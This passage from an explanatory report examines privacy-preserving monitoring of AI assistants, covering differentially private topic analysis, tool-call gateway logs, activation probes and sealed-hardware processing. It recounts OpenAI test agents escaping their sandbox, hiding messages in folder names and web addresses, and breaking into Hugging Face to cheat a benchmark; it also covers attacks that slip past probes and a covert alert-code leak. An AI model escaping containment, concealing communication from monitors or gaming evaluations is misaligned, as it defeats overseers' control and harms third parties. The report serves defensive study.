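The noise calculated above protects one conversation. Suppose a ward secretary wrote 40 of the 400 letters. Removing them all would lower the count from 400 to 360, and noise of about 3 is too small to hide that change. The effective ε for her 40 letters together is 40, which gives a risk multiplier of more than 10^17, so the guarantee is worthless to her.

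To protect her with ε = 1, the software must add noise with a scale of 40. The published number would then be within 120 of the true one 95% of the time, so the hospital might report anything from 280 to 520 letters.

The usual remedy is to cap how many conversations each person contributes. If the software counts at most five per user, the scale falls to 5 and the noise mostly stays below 15, but the count leaves out 35 of the secretary's letters. If it counts only one per user, the scale falls back to 1, but the result is the number of people who wrote letters, not the number of letters.

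The privacy loss from repeated reports depends on whether ε is measured per conversation or per person. Each conversation belongs to a single day, so a month of daily counts with ε = 1 still gives each conversation an ε of 1. Someone who uses the assistant every day appears in all 30 reports, so her ε adds up to 30.

Companies can therefore quote a small ε that protects much less than a reader might assume. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for analysing how people use AI features on their devices. The system's guarantee covers a single upload from a device, though Google's researchers plan to allow other units of protection.

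### How Urania works

Urania, which Google researchers presented in June 2025, does roughly the same job as Clio but with a formal privacy guarantee. In its design, the model that writes the descriptions never sees a conversation (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025).

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into a vector, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the groups, with noise in their positions. Each conversation joins the group with the nearest centre.
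3. Software adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups whose noisy size falls below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes a title and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

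If the fixed list came from users' conversations, it could reveal a rare name that only one user had typed. Liu and colleagues therefore tried building lists from public chats, and from the private ones with a noisy threshold. With ε = 1, a δ of one in 100,000 and five keywords per conversation, their formula gives a threshold of 55. A word that occurs in only one conversation then has a probability of less than two in a million of getting onto the list, and a word that occurs in about 55 has an even chance.

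Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and compared its topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio without formal privacy guarantees. The table adds up the ε values for the four steps that use private data: clustering, group sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Share of the non-private version's topics that Urania found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
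| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 8% |

Even the strongest of these privacy settings has a risk multiplier of 148. As ε fell, the number of groups dropped from about 3,700 to 300 because the private clustering put many centres where there were no conversations. The descriptions also became vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private version put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania, the private version, put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

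A language model judge nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. That is weak evidence, since the judge scored both versions below 1.4 out of 5 when it graded them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would mind the vagueness more.

Later work at Google tries to avoid the sharp fall in quality. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative to Urania that omits the clustering. A language model proposes topics from the keywords that pass a noisy threshold, then sorts the conversations into them. When ε is very small, few or no keywords pass, and the model relies on general knowledge to suggest topics. The result is coarse but still makes sense, and rare subjects disappear from it first.

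A large dataset also helps. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. The total ε was at most 0.04 with δ = 0, so the risk multiplier for one conversation is at most about 1.04. Even for a user with forty conversations in the sample, ε would be at most 1.6 and the multiplier about 5. The study still found over 800 groups, such as designs for restaurant menus and pictures of the user with a celebrity. But nobody could check the classifications against the conversations or see whether a user came back. The researchers treat the results as rough rankings.

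### Attacks on Urania

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Urania leaks. They wrote 99 artificial conversations on ordinary subjects and one sensitive conversation about health, then ran the system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. They used a simple detector to predict from the summaries which runs had included it. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

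This is weak evidence for Urania, because the detector hardly worked against the unprotected system either. The test also used ε = 21, for which the formula allows a risk multiplier of over a billion.

Annamalai and colleagues tried a much stronger attack, the planted chats of Cliopatra. They gave Urania the setup most favorable to the attacker, using the list of possible diseases as its keyword list. Against Clio, every disease the attacker named was correct. Against Urania with ε = 25, between 15% and 51% were correct, depending on the model family. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into the summary, so the attacker could no longer trust it. With ε = 50, between 58% and 100% were correct.

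Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values of ε to compare Urania with Clio's automated privacy check, and they warn that neither value gives adequate protection in the worst case. The formula guarantees almost no privacy at ε = 25, but the noise protected users better than that in practice. An attack designed for Urania might remove this extra protection. Annamalai and colleagues also mention the loss of quality and the possibility that one user has many conversations, which their test did not include.

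### Private semantic plans

In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) mainly criticises Urania for not showing how common a given concept is across a whole collection. Urania's groups come from the data, so they can differ from one analysis to the next, and conversations about one concept can end up in several groups. Razeghi also objects that the privacy guarantee covers only single conversations. A user with many conversations affects the positions of the group centres and the sizes and keywords of several groups, so her protection gets weaker with every conversation, and Urania sets no limit on how weak it can get.

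Razeghi's alternative starts from a list of concepts that the analyst fixes in advance, using public or separate data.

1. Software matches each record to a few concepts, at most three in the main experiments, with weights that add up to no more than 1.
2. It adds up the weights for each user. If the total exceeds a cap B, it scales all that user's weights down to fit.
3. It sums the weights of all users and adds Laplace noise with a scale of B/ε to each concept. With B = 1, someone with forty conversations has no more influence than someone with one.
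4. It publishes the ten concepts with the highest noisy totals, which Razeghi calls the semantic plan.
5. A language model writes a report from the plan alone, and a checking program rejects any statement that the plan doesn't support.

Differential privacy doesn't stop a language model from inventing a trend, so a private report can still be false. The last step deals with this problem.

Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and on reviews from Amazon and Yelp, not on chatbot logs. With each user capped at B = 1, adding noise to the whole list of concepts preserved nearly all the weight of the ten main concepts in both sets of reviews. Another experiment added artificial records about one extra concept. The concept seldom appeared in the plan when there were few such records, and appeared more often as their number grew. Noise explains only part of this, since a list of the ten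 most common concepts would leave out a rare one anyway.

### Why the guarantee cannot find one person

The trouble with rare events follows from the definition:

1. Differential privacy limits how much a report can depend on whether any one person, or any one conversation, is in the data.
2. Some safety monitoring exists to find one person or one conversation. A useful alarm sounds when that conversation is there and stays silent when it isn't.
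3. Such an alarm depends almost entirely on one conversation.
4. So no such alarm can be differentially private with a small ε.

If E in the formula stands for "the alarm sounds", the share of real cases that the alarm catches can't exceed e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. This limit applies to any possible method. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) describes finding outliers and protecting privacy as "intrinsically conflicting tasks". *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method from Google for answering questions about text collections, excludes questions about individual records for a similar reason.

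One could accept a larger ε. The table shows how well an alarm for a single event works under Laplace noise if one false alarm is allowed per 1,000 counts.

| ε | Risk multiplier | Share of single events caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 77% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99% |

The alarm is useful only at values of ε where the privacy guarantee limits almost nothing. A company that runs it with ε = 10 can still call it differentially private, but users learn very little from that term.

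Changing the definition of differential privacy is more promising. According to *DPOAD* (2022), a method for outsourcing anomaly detection, most researchers who combine anomaly detection with differential privacy have relaxed the privacy guarantee. DPOAD applies the full guarantee to only a set percentage of the data.

Kearns and colleagues divide the population into protected people and targets, and guarantee differential privacy only to the protected. Their example is a search for terrorists in records of who contacted whom. The search starts from a known target and looks for people closely connected to the targets found so far. Nobody knows in advance who else is a target, so an investigator has to check people one at a time, and each check takes resources. When the algorithm has to jump to a new part of the network, it adds noise to the measure of closeness it uses to choose whom to check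 next. In experiments on two large social networks, it found almost as many targets as a version without noise.

This method lets a monitor find people without its results exposing the contacts of anyone who is protected. But the guarantee applies only to what outsiders can infer from later actions, such as an arrest. The investigators have all the records and may check many innocent people. The method also needs a reliable check and a defensible rule about who loses protection. In the porter's case, the only reliable check is to read the conversation.

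Differentially private statistics can also show that a new kind of problem exists, and a separate, narrower procedure can then look for the cases. Suppose dozens of nurses paste in a fraudulent email that tells the assistant to reveal passwords. A Urania-style report might show a new group of conversations about passwords. Staff could then write artificial examples of the email, train a classifier on them and have it flag matching conversations for a few authorised people. Tucker-Ray and colleagues did something similar when they tried out publicly posted prompts to see what a topic looked like without opening anyone's conversation.

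I think this is the best of the four replies, but it doesn't refute the argument. The classifier that finds the cases isn't differentially private and needs other safeguards. The statistics also reveal only problems that are already fairly common. If a new keyword must appear in about 55 conversations before it surfaces, the first few dozen victims go unnoticed.

### Differential privacy in the four hospital cases

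Whether the software can detect the leak depends on whom the guarantee protects. If the software counts uploads, the noise hides the clerk's single upload, as in the worked example. If it counts the patients whose records went to unapproved addresses, the count rises from 0 to perhaps 300. Each patient changes that count by at most 1, so noise with a scale of 1 protects every patient and still leaves the leak obvious. The software would have to recognise patient numbers in uploaded files, and the guarantee wouldn't cover the clerk. A leak of one patient's record would still go unnoticed.

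If the software had a category that matched the questions in the forty-session attack, noise that protects single conversations would leave the rise of 40 clearly visible. Noise that protects users would hide it, because the stolen login counts as one user. A guarantee strong enough to satisfy Razeghi would therefore hide the attack. In practice, as with Clio, the questions would probably not fall into one category, and the hospital would need a score for each account.

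Differential privacy works well for detecting the decline in the quality of dose advice. In the earlier example, excessive doses rose from 72 in 1,200 conversations to 108 after the update. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such months by about 13, and noise with a scale of 1 adds almost nothing to that. If the hospital protects each patient rather than each conversation, and caps each patient at five conversations, the typical shift grows to about 16, so the hospital may need a longer period to be sure that the advice got worse.

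Publishing counts with added noise can also reveal problems that a minimum group size hides. With 60 drugs and about 20 conversations on each, a minimum of 25 removed every drug from the report. With noise, the hospital can publish the number of excessive doses for all 60 drugs with a total ε of 1, provided each conversation concerns only one drug. If 12 of the 20 doses for one drug were excessive, that count would stand out, because the largest of 60 noise values exceeds 6.4 only about one time in 20. Without sending any patient's record, the hospital could send these counts to the provider, which needs them to repair the model.

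Differential privacy does not help with the porter's threat. The threat appears in one conversation from one person, so any report that reliably revealed it would break the privacy guarantee. Even with an exact count of one threat, the duty officer wouldn't know whom to protect before Friday.

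## Monitoring network traffic and model internals instead of text

Minimum group sizes and added noise protect people after software has read their conversations. A monitor can also work without reading the text. "Network-level monitoring" can mean either of two ways to do this. One watches the computer network and records which machines an AI system contacts, when, and how much data it sends. The other measures signals inside the model's neural network while it processes a prompt. Neither method shows readable text to a person, but both can still reveal personal information, and they detect different harms.

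### What traffic records contain

A flow record is a row of data about one connection between two machines. It typically holds the start time, the duration, both machines' addresses and the number of bytes sent each way. Like an itemised phone bill, it doesn't include the content of the communication. Encryption doesn't hide these fields, because the network needs the addresses to deliver the data.

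An agent leaves a fuller record because it acts through tools, which are programs it can call to search the web, open a file or send one. An organisation can route every call through a gateway, a server that checks and logs them. At the hospital, this could work as follows.

1. The network gives the agent no direct route to the internet, so each call has to go to the gateway.
2. The gateway looks up the tool and the destination on a list that the hospital has approved.
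3. It passes the call on, blocks it or asks a person to confirm it.
4. It logs the time, an account code, the tool, the destination, the number of bytes and the result.
5. Other software compares the log with the agent's usual behaviour and raises an alert if, for example, the agent contacts a new address or sends far more data than normal.

The gateway handles the whole call, including any attached file, so its log is free of text only if the hospital chooses not to record any. Web addresses are easy to overlook, but they can contain search terms, such as a patient's name and illness, so the hospital should normally log only the site's name.

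### The hospital leak in the gateway log

Suppose the hospital has a gateway but no approved list yet, and the clerk's agent uploads the spreadsheet to the file-conversion service. The log might contain these rows (all invented).

| Time | Account | Tool | Destination | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:41:07 | C-2093 | Open file | Hospital file server | 1 KB | 61 KB |
| 10:41:52 | C-2093 | Web search | Approved search service | 1 KB | 38 KB |
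| 10:42:15 | C-2093 | Upload file | File-conversion site, never contacted before | 62 KB | 2 KB |
| 10:42:31 | C-2093 | Download file | Same site | 1 KB | 58 KB |
| 10:42:40 | C-2093 | Save file | Hospital file server | 59 KB | 1 KB |

The third row is the leak. Three hundred appointments take up about 60 KB, less than a phone photo, so a rule that flags unusually large transfers would miss it. A rule that flags new destinations would catch it, but an agent that searches the web contacts new sites all day, and the security team would soon ignore the alerts. A rule that combines the destination with the amounts sent and received works better. Reading a web page means sending little and receiving a lot, while this connection sent 62 KB to an unknown site and received almost nothing. The first row shows that the agent opened a file of nearly the same size a minute earlier, which makes it fairly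 clear what left the hospital.

With an approved list, the gateway would have blocked the third call and no patient data would have left. This is the only method so far that prevents the leak instead of reporting it. But staff will keep asking for more sites, and somebody has to judge each request.

The log exists only if the agent's calls pass through the hospital's gateway. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the upload goes directly to the conversion site, and the hospital's network records only an encrypted connection to the provider. The hospital would then need the provider's record of tool calls or a contract requiring the provider to route those calls through the hospital's gateway.

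### What traffic records showed in agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran in a research environment without the safeguards that customers' systems have. OpenAI's report on the incident describes what its network monitoring detected.

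On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a machine tries many entry points on other machines. Staff traced it to the hacking tests and found that agents were using an internal software store to pass messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. A second alert came on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI connected them with the break-in only after a third alert, on 19 July, about unusual requests concerning accounts and permissions.

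The traffic monitoring therefore worked at least twice before the break-in. But a port sweep during a hacking test looks like part of the test, and the alert didn't show what the agents were trying to do.

The incident also exposed a weakness of approved lists. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach the software store, which could reach the internet. OpenAI now limits outgoing connections to a tighter list and also checks the approved connections for intrusions, leaked data and unusual volume. The agents had also hidden their messages in folder names and web addresses. A log without full addresses would have protected ordinary users' privacy but missed those messages. The hospital could keep full addresses for a few days in a separate encrypted store, which would also help it find an uploaded file and get it deleted.

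At Hugging Face, an approved list kept the agents out of the production database, according to Crosley's personal blog post *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It needed more than traffic records to find out what the agents had done. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed their actions from the agents' own logs on an outside service, matched these with its platform's logs, and used AI models to decipher most of the encrypted instructions.

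In a smaller case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing a model that ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

### When metadata is personal data

Metadata, information about a communication other than its content, can identify people. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in 2016, in a case Patrick Breyer brought against Germany. Federal government websites stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet, after each visit. As Helbing explains in *CJEU, judgment of 19 October 2016, C-582/14, Breyer*, the government did this to trace attacks and defend the sites against them. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that the internet provider changes a customer's address from time to time, so the government could not tell from an address alone who had visited.

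The Court ruled that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help, according to European Sources Online's *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). The Court also ruled that the operator may have a legitimate interest in storing such data to protect itself against cyberattacks. Its test for personal data resembles the one in the later SRB case, where the same comments could be personal data for one holder and not for another.

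The hospital's gateway log is personal data for the hospital, which can look up whose account C-2093 is. It records working hours and breaks as well as tool use, and a destination such as a trade union's website or an addiction clinic's booking page can be sensitive in itself. The provider may see only one internet address for the whole hospital, which doesn't single anyone out. If a nurse logs in from home, the address belongs to one household, and the Court's test applies. The ruling doesn't stop either organisation from monitoring traffic, but both need a legal basis and a deletion date even for records that contain no text.

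### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Traffic can also reveal what a conversation is about. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a paper by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether an eavesdropper such as an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same wireless network could recognise the topic of an encrypted chat.

Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces while the model is still generating it. Encryption scrambles each piece but adds a constant number of bytes, so an eavesdropper can work out the length of each piece and see the pauses between them.

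1. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora.
2. They recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets that came back.
3. They trained classifiers to tell from these numbers whether a conversation was about money laundering, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that the classifiers had never encountered.

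The researchers scored each classifier by its precision averaged over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier gets 100% and guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored over 97% for 17 of the 28 models and at least 71% for the rest. The lengths alone were usually enough for a high score.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, the eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm, and for eight of these models, it could find 50%. The researchers acknowledge that these projections rest on little data. For several other models, precision at 50% recall drops to 10.5%, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary test questions would produce. One such false alarm could therefore have cut the precision of any of the eight models from 100% to 10.5%.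 The 100 target questions were also close paraphrases that probably got similar answers, and a broad subject such as "illness" would be harder to recognise. However, the attack improved as the researchers collected more data, and an eavesdropper could observe the same person many times.

They tested three fixes on GPT-4o-mini, a model that was both easy to attack and hard to protect.

| Fix | How it works | Score before | Score after |
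|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The server adds meaningless text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | The server sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | The server mixes in fake packets, which doubles or triples the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Batching helped much more with most of the other models tested. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft add padding in a field called "obfuscation", and Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk to its own service. Some other providers declined to act, and several had not replied by November 2025. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) had separately found that the timing and size of packets leak information about encrypted prompts and answers. The hospital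 could also ask for each answer in one piece.

Whisper Leak also affects what a monitor should store. A security team that keeps the size and time of every packet has the same data as the eavesdropper, and anyone with access to it could look for conversations about depression or union membership. An ordinary flow record holds only totals for a connection, which reveal much less. Even so, McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research which found that a translation's total length can suggest the target language.

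### How a probe works

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, the activations. Texts that differ in meaning produce different patterns. A probe is a small classifier that looks for one such pattern. The simplest kind calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

x is the list of activations for one token and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant b. The function σ turns the sum into a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of harm.

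Suppose a model had only three activations per token, with the values 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6. The products add up to 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7. Adding b = −0.7 gives 1.0, and σ turns this into 0.73. Training adjusts the weights and b until harmful examples get high values and harmless ones get low values.

One alarming word shouldn't trigger an alert, because a nurse has good reasons to type "overdose". Probes therefore usually combine the scores of many tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic tested on Claude's real traffic. The system keeps a running average of the scores and updates it with each new token. It only has to store that one number between tokens, so the probe needs no stored text or activations.

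Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all 46 layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small language model that reads the text takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. A provider can therefore use probes to score every conversation, including those whose text it has promised not to keep.

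### Probes in production

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to trick a model into giving such help, with its threshold set to block 0.1% of ordinary chats from the public WildChat collection. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a text-reading classifier built on a small Claude model, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did.

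The two kinds of classifier made different mistakes, so Anthropic combined them. The probe scores every exchange, and a text-reading classifier examines only those with suspicious scores. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the combined system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. It used 3.5% as much computing power as Anthropic's previous system. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness.

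At the same rates, about 330 of the hospital's 6,000 daily conversations would go to the text-reading classifier, and about three would be flagged. The 0.05% flag rate includes any real attacks, so the false-alarm rate can't be higher than that. It also applies to a narrow subject that hospital staff seldom discuss, and a probe for threats or self-harm would probably flag many more conversations.

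Google has put probes into the public versions of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several probe designs with a language model that reads the text. The table shows what share of harmless texts each method flagged and what share of attacks it missed.

| Test texts | Simplest probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
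|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary coding requests | 1.1% flagged | 0.7% flagged | 0.3% flagged |
| Harmless: questions about security | 11.4% flagged | 6.7% flagged | 14.1% flagged |
| Attack: short requests | 13.7% missed | 8.6% missed | 8.6% missed |
| Attack: requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% missed | 3.0% missed | 6.1% missed |
| Attack: conversations that turn harmful over several messages | 63.3% missed | 26.3% missed | 13.5% missed |
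| Attack: requests disguised as stories | 47.6% missed | 42.5% missed | 20.7% missed |

The simplest probe averages over the whole prompt, so a harmful sentence barely affects the result when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model and does about as well on short requests, but it misses twice as many of the attacks that build up slowly or hide in a story. Using the probe and passing about 8% of the texts to the language model gave fewer errors than either method alone, although the uncertainty was large.

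Developers need thousands of labelled examples to build a probe, so probes avoid the need for text only once they are in use. Anthropic generated its examples artificially. Google also used real traffic after removing personal data, but redacted text still contains much that can identify a person.

### Recovering text from the numbers

People can't read activations directly, so companies may be tempted to store them instead of conversations. Some systems also run a model's first layers on the user's device and send only the activations to a server, so that the text itself stays on the device. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) warns that people typically treat this as a privacy boundary because they assume nobody can turn the activations back into text.

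A model's activations can be turned back into the text that produced them. Research has proved that no two different texts give the same sequence of activations in a model's last layer, so the activations contain the same information as the text. Because a language model works from left to right, the activations for the first token depend only on that token. Somebody with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can try possible first tokens until one reproduces those activations, then do the same for each later token. Anyone can get the weights of a model whose developer has published them. For a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, the provider has them.

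Other outputs also reveal text, but less reliably. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that methods exist for recovering text from embeddings, which are single lists of numbers that represent a whole sentence or document. Clio's lists of 768 numbers are embeddings. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) used the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens to reconstruct exactly natural texts of up to 17 tokens, or about a dozen words, which is enough for a name and a diagnosis.

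Under the GDPR's test, the provider has a means of identifying people from stored activations, and using it takes only computing time. The provider should therefore apply the same retention period and access rules to logs of activations and embeddings as to logs of conversations. To protect this data while the server processes it, the hospital would need a separate safeguard, such as hardware that isolates the processing.

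Nobody can reconstruct a conversation from a probe's final score, because it is a single number. But a self-harm score that the provider stores under an account is still health data.

### Compared with monitors that read text

A program that reads a conversation, stores a score and deletes the text can protect people as well as a probe does. Both process personal data, so both need a legal basis. But with a probe, no second system receives a copy of the conversation, so there are fewer places where the conversation could leak.

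Monitors that read text, however, can give reasons for a flag. A language model can write that a user asked how to switch off the alarms in a drug store. A probe gives only a score, such as 0.97, so a reviewer has to open the conversation to find out why it was flagged. A monitor that gives no reasons may therefore lead people to read more conversations. Free-text explanations can contain names and illnesses, so choosing from a short list of fixed reasons is probably the best compromise.

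Text also reveals intentions. OpenAI has since extended a monitor that examines both the reasoning its models write down before they act and the actions themselves. It believes this monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI is assessing its own product, but the estimate is plausible because text about getting into another company's systems is easier to judge than a port sweep.

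Reading an agent's reasoning intrudes on privacy, because the reasoning repeats what the agent has found in files and mailboxes. The hospital could monitor the reasoning of agents that can send data out, and rely on probes and traffic records for staff who only ask questions.

### Traffic records and probes in the four hospital cases

Traffic records work best for the leak, as the gateway log showed. But if the agent had used an approved service, such as the hospital's own email, the destination would have looked normal, and only a check of the file's contents would have revealed the patient data. A probe for misuse would probably not detect the leak, since the clerk asked for something harmless. A provider could train a probe to recognise patient records in an outgoing file, but neither Anthropic's nor Google's results show how well that would work.

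In the attack over forty sessions, the traffic may reveal the stolen login even though the questions look innocent. The outsider connects from an unfamiliar address, perhaps when the radiographer is off duty or while she is logged in at the hospital. To notice this, the hospital has to record where and when she normally works, and an attacker who connects through a computer in the same town can avoid the address check. Probes are weak here because Google's selected probe missed a quarter of the attacks that developed within one conversation, and this attack starts each session afresh. A low threshold might pick up slightly raised scores, but only if somebody keeps the scores and links them by account.

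Traffic records can show that answers became slower or longer after the update, but not that the doses are wrong. Probes are not much better. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared them with a simpler signal, the model's confidence as measured by the probabilities it gives its own words. In all but the smallest models, that confidence detected false answers at least as well as probes did. A probe can, however, give a warning before the model has written anything, which could prompt the assistant to look up the dose first. Probes are also hard to compare across updates, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. If the provider retrains the probe after the update, a change in the average score may come from the new probe and not from worse advice. The pharmacists' table of drugs, doses and kidney function is a better tool.

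In the network traffic, the porter's threat looks like a short message from an ordinary login late in the evening. A probe could flag it while the model is still processing it, without storing any text, which would give the hospital time to act before Friday. But the score doesn't identify the porter or his colleague, so the hospital would have to set the system up to keep the conversation's text when the score is high and send it to the duty officer. The system could delete the text of unflagged conversations as soon as the assistant had answered.

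## Processing conversations in sealed hardware

A classifier can delete a message seconds after checking it, but until then the readable text is in the memory of a machine that the provider runs, where an administrator could copy it. Confidential computing prevents this by processing data in an isolated part of a chip that the machine's operator can't look into, while a monitor running inside that part can still read the full text.

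Most services already encrypt data in transit and in storage. Encryption in transit protects a message crossing the network, which is why the eavesdropper in *Whisper Leak* had only packet sizes and timings to work with. Encryption in storage keeps a thief from reading a stolen disk. Neither protects data while a program is using it, because ordinary software needs readable text. Confidential computing also keeps the data encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only inside the processor.

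### From the sealed start to the agreed output

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the basic sequence. The hardware first proves what it is running, then receives the key, and only then decrypts anything. Suppose the nurse's request for Ana Ferreira's discharge letter goes to a provider that works this way.

1. The provider's server starts an isolated environment. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
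2. The chip computes a measurement of the software it has loaded. This is a short number that works like a fingerprint, since changing one character of the code gives a completely different number.
3. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key that belongs to it and that the chip's maker vouches for. Sending this signed statement to whoever wants to rely on the machine is called attestation.
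4. The hospital's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of versions it accepts. If both are right, it gives the environment the key to the nurse's prompt.
5. Inside the environment, the software decrypts the prompt, the model writes the letter, and a safety classifier checks the exchange.
6. The environment sends the encrypted letter to the nurse, releases whatever safety signal the two sides have agreed on, and erases the text.

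The classifier has to run in step 5 because the text is readable nowhere else on the provider's side. It can block an answer without sending a report. If it does send reports, the hospital and the provider must agree beforehand on what information leaves the environment and who receives it, because a monitor that is allowed to export whole conversations defeats the purpose of sealing them.

Even a narrow output can leak personal data. Suppose each alert gives the provider only one of eight categories and one of four severities, which makes 32 possible signals. A classifier with a hidden instruction could use one signal for each letter of the alphabet and one for a space, and spell the patient name "Ana Ferreira" in twelve false alerts. To rule this out, someone has to inspect the code. A daily limit on alerts would also slow such a leak.

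### Apple, Google and OpenAI

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody but the user, not even Apple, can access the data. The server keeps nothing after answering. Before sending a request, the user's device checks a public log to make sure the server runs only software Apple has published. Technical logs can leave the server only in fields Apple approved in advance, as Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains.

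Outsiders can check more of Apple's Private Cloud Compute than of most cloud services. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the research tools Apple opened to everyone in October 2024, including source code for some components and a virtual copy of a server that researchers can run themselves. Apple also pays for reports of flaws. Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over the provisioning system, and Apple (2025) published the statement with the auditor's report.

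Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that it would also run on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple then had to protect its users from Google's data centre staff. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system and can add entries but not change old ones. For software that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's compromised key is not enough to fake it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections that summer.

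Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models in sealed parts of Google's own AI chips for Pixel phone features such as summaries of recordings. Google, too, says that only the user can access the data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system before launch and found that the timing of requests might let someone link a request to a user. Google considered the risk low because the system handles many people's requests at once.

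A filter inside either system could refuse a harmful request, but the company would have difficulty finding out who sent it. Apple sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address, and Google also uses relays for this. This protects privacy, but it also means that neither company could connect forty innocent-looking sessions from one account without redesigning its system.

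Google has also used sealed hardware for monitoring. In the system that Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted records, and a language model inside the sealed environment answers a fixed question about each one, such as what its topic is. Only totals with added noise leave the environment.

OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without letting its staff read customers' conversations. It presented Private Inference in September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November. Faisal reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) that customers' prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside attested hardware, which OpenAI's engineers should be unable to see inside. OpenAI offers Private Inference alongside Private Safety Processing, which searches for misuse and, according to OpenAI, shows staff only the category and severity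 of an alert.

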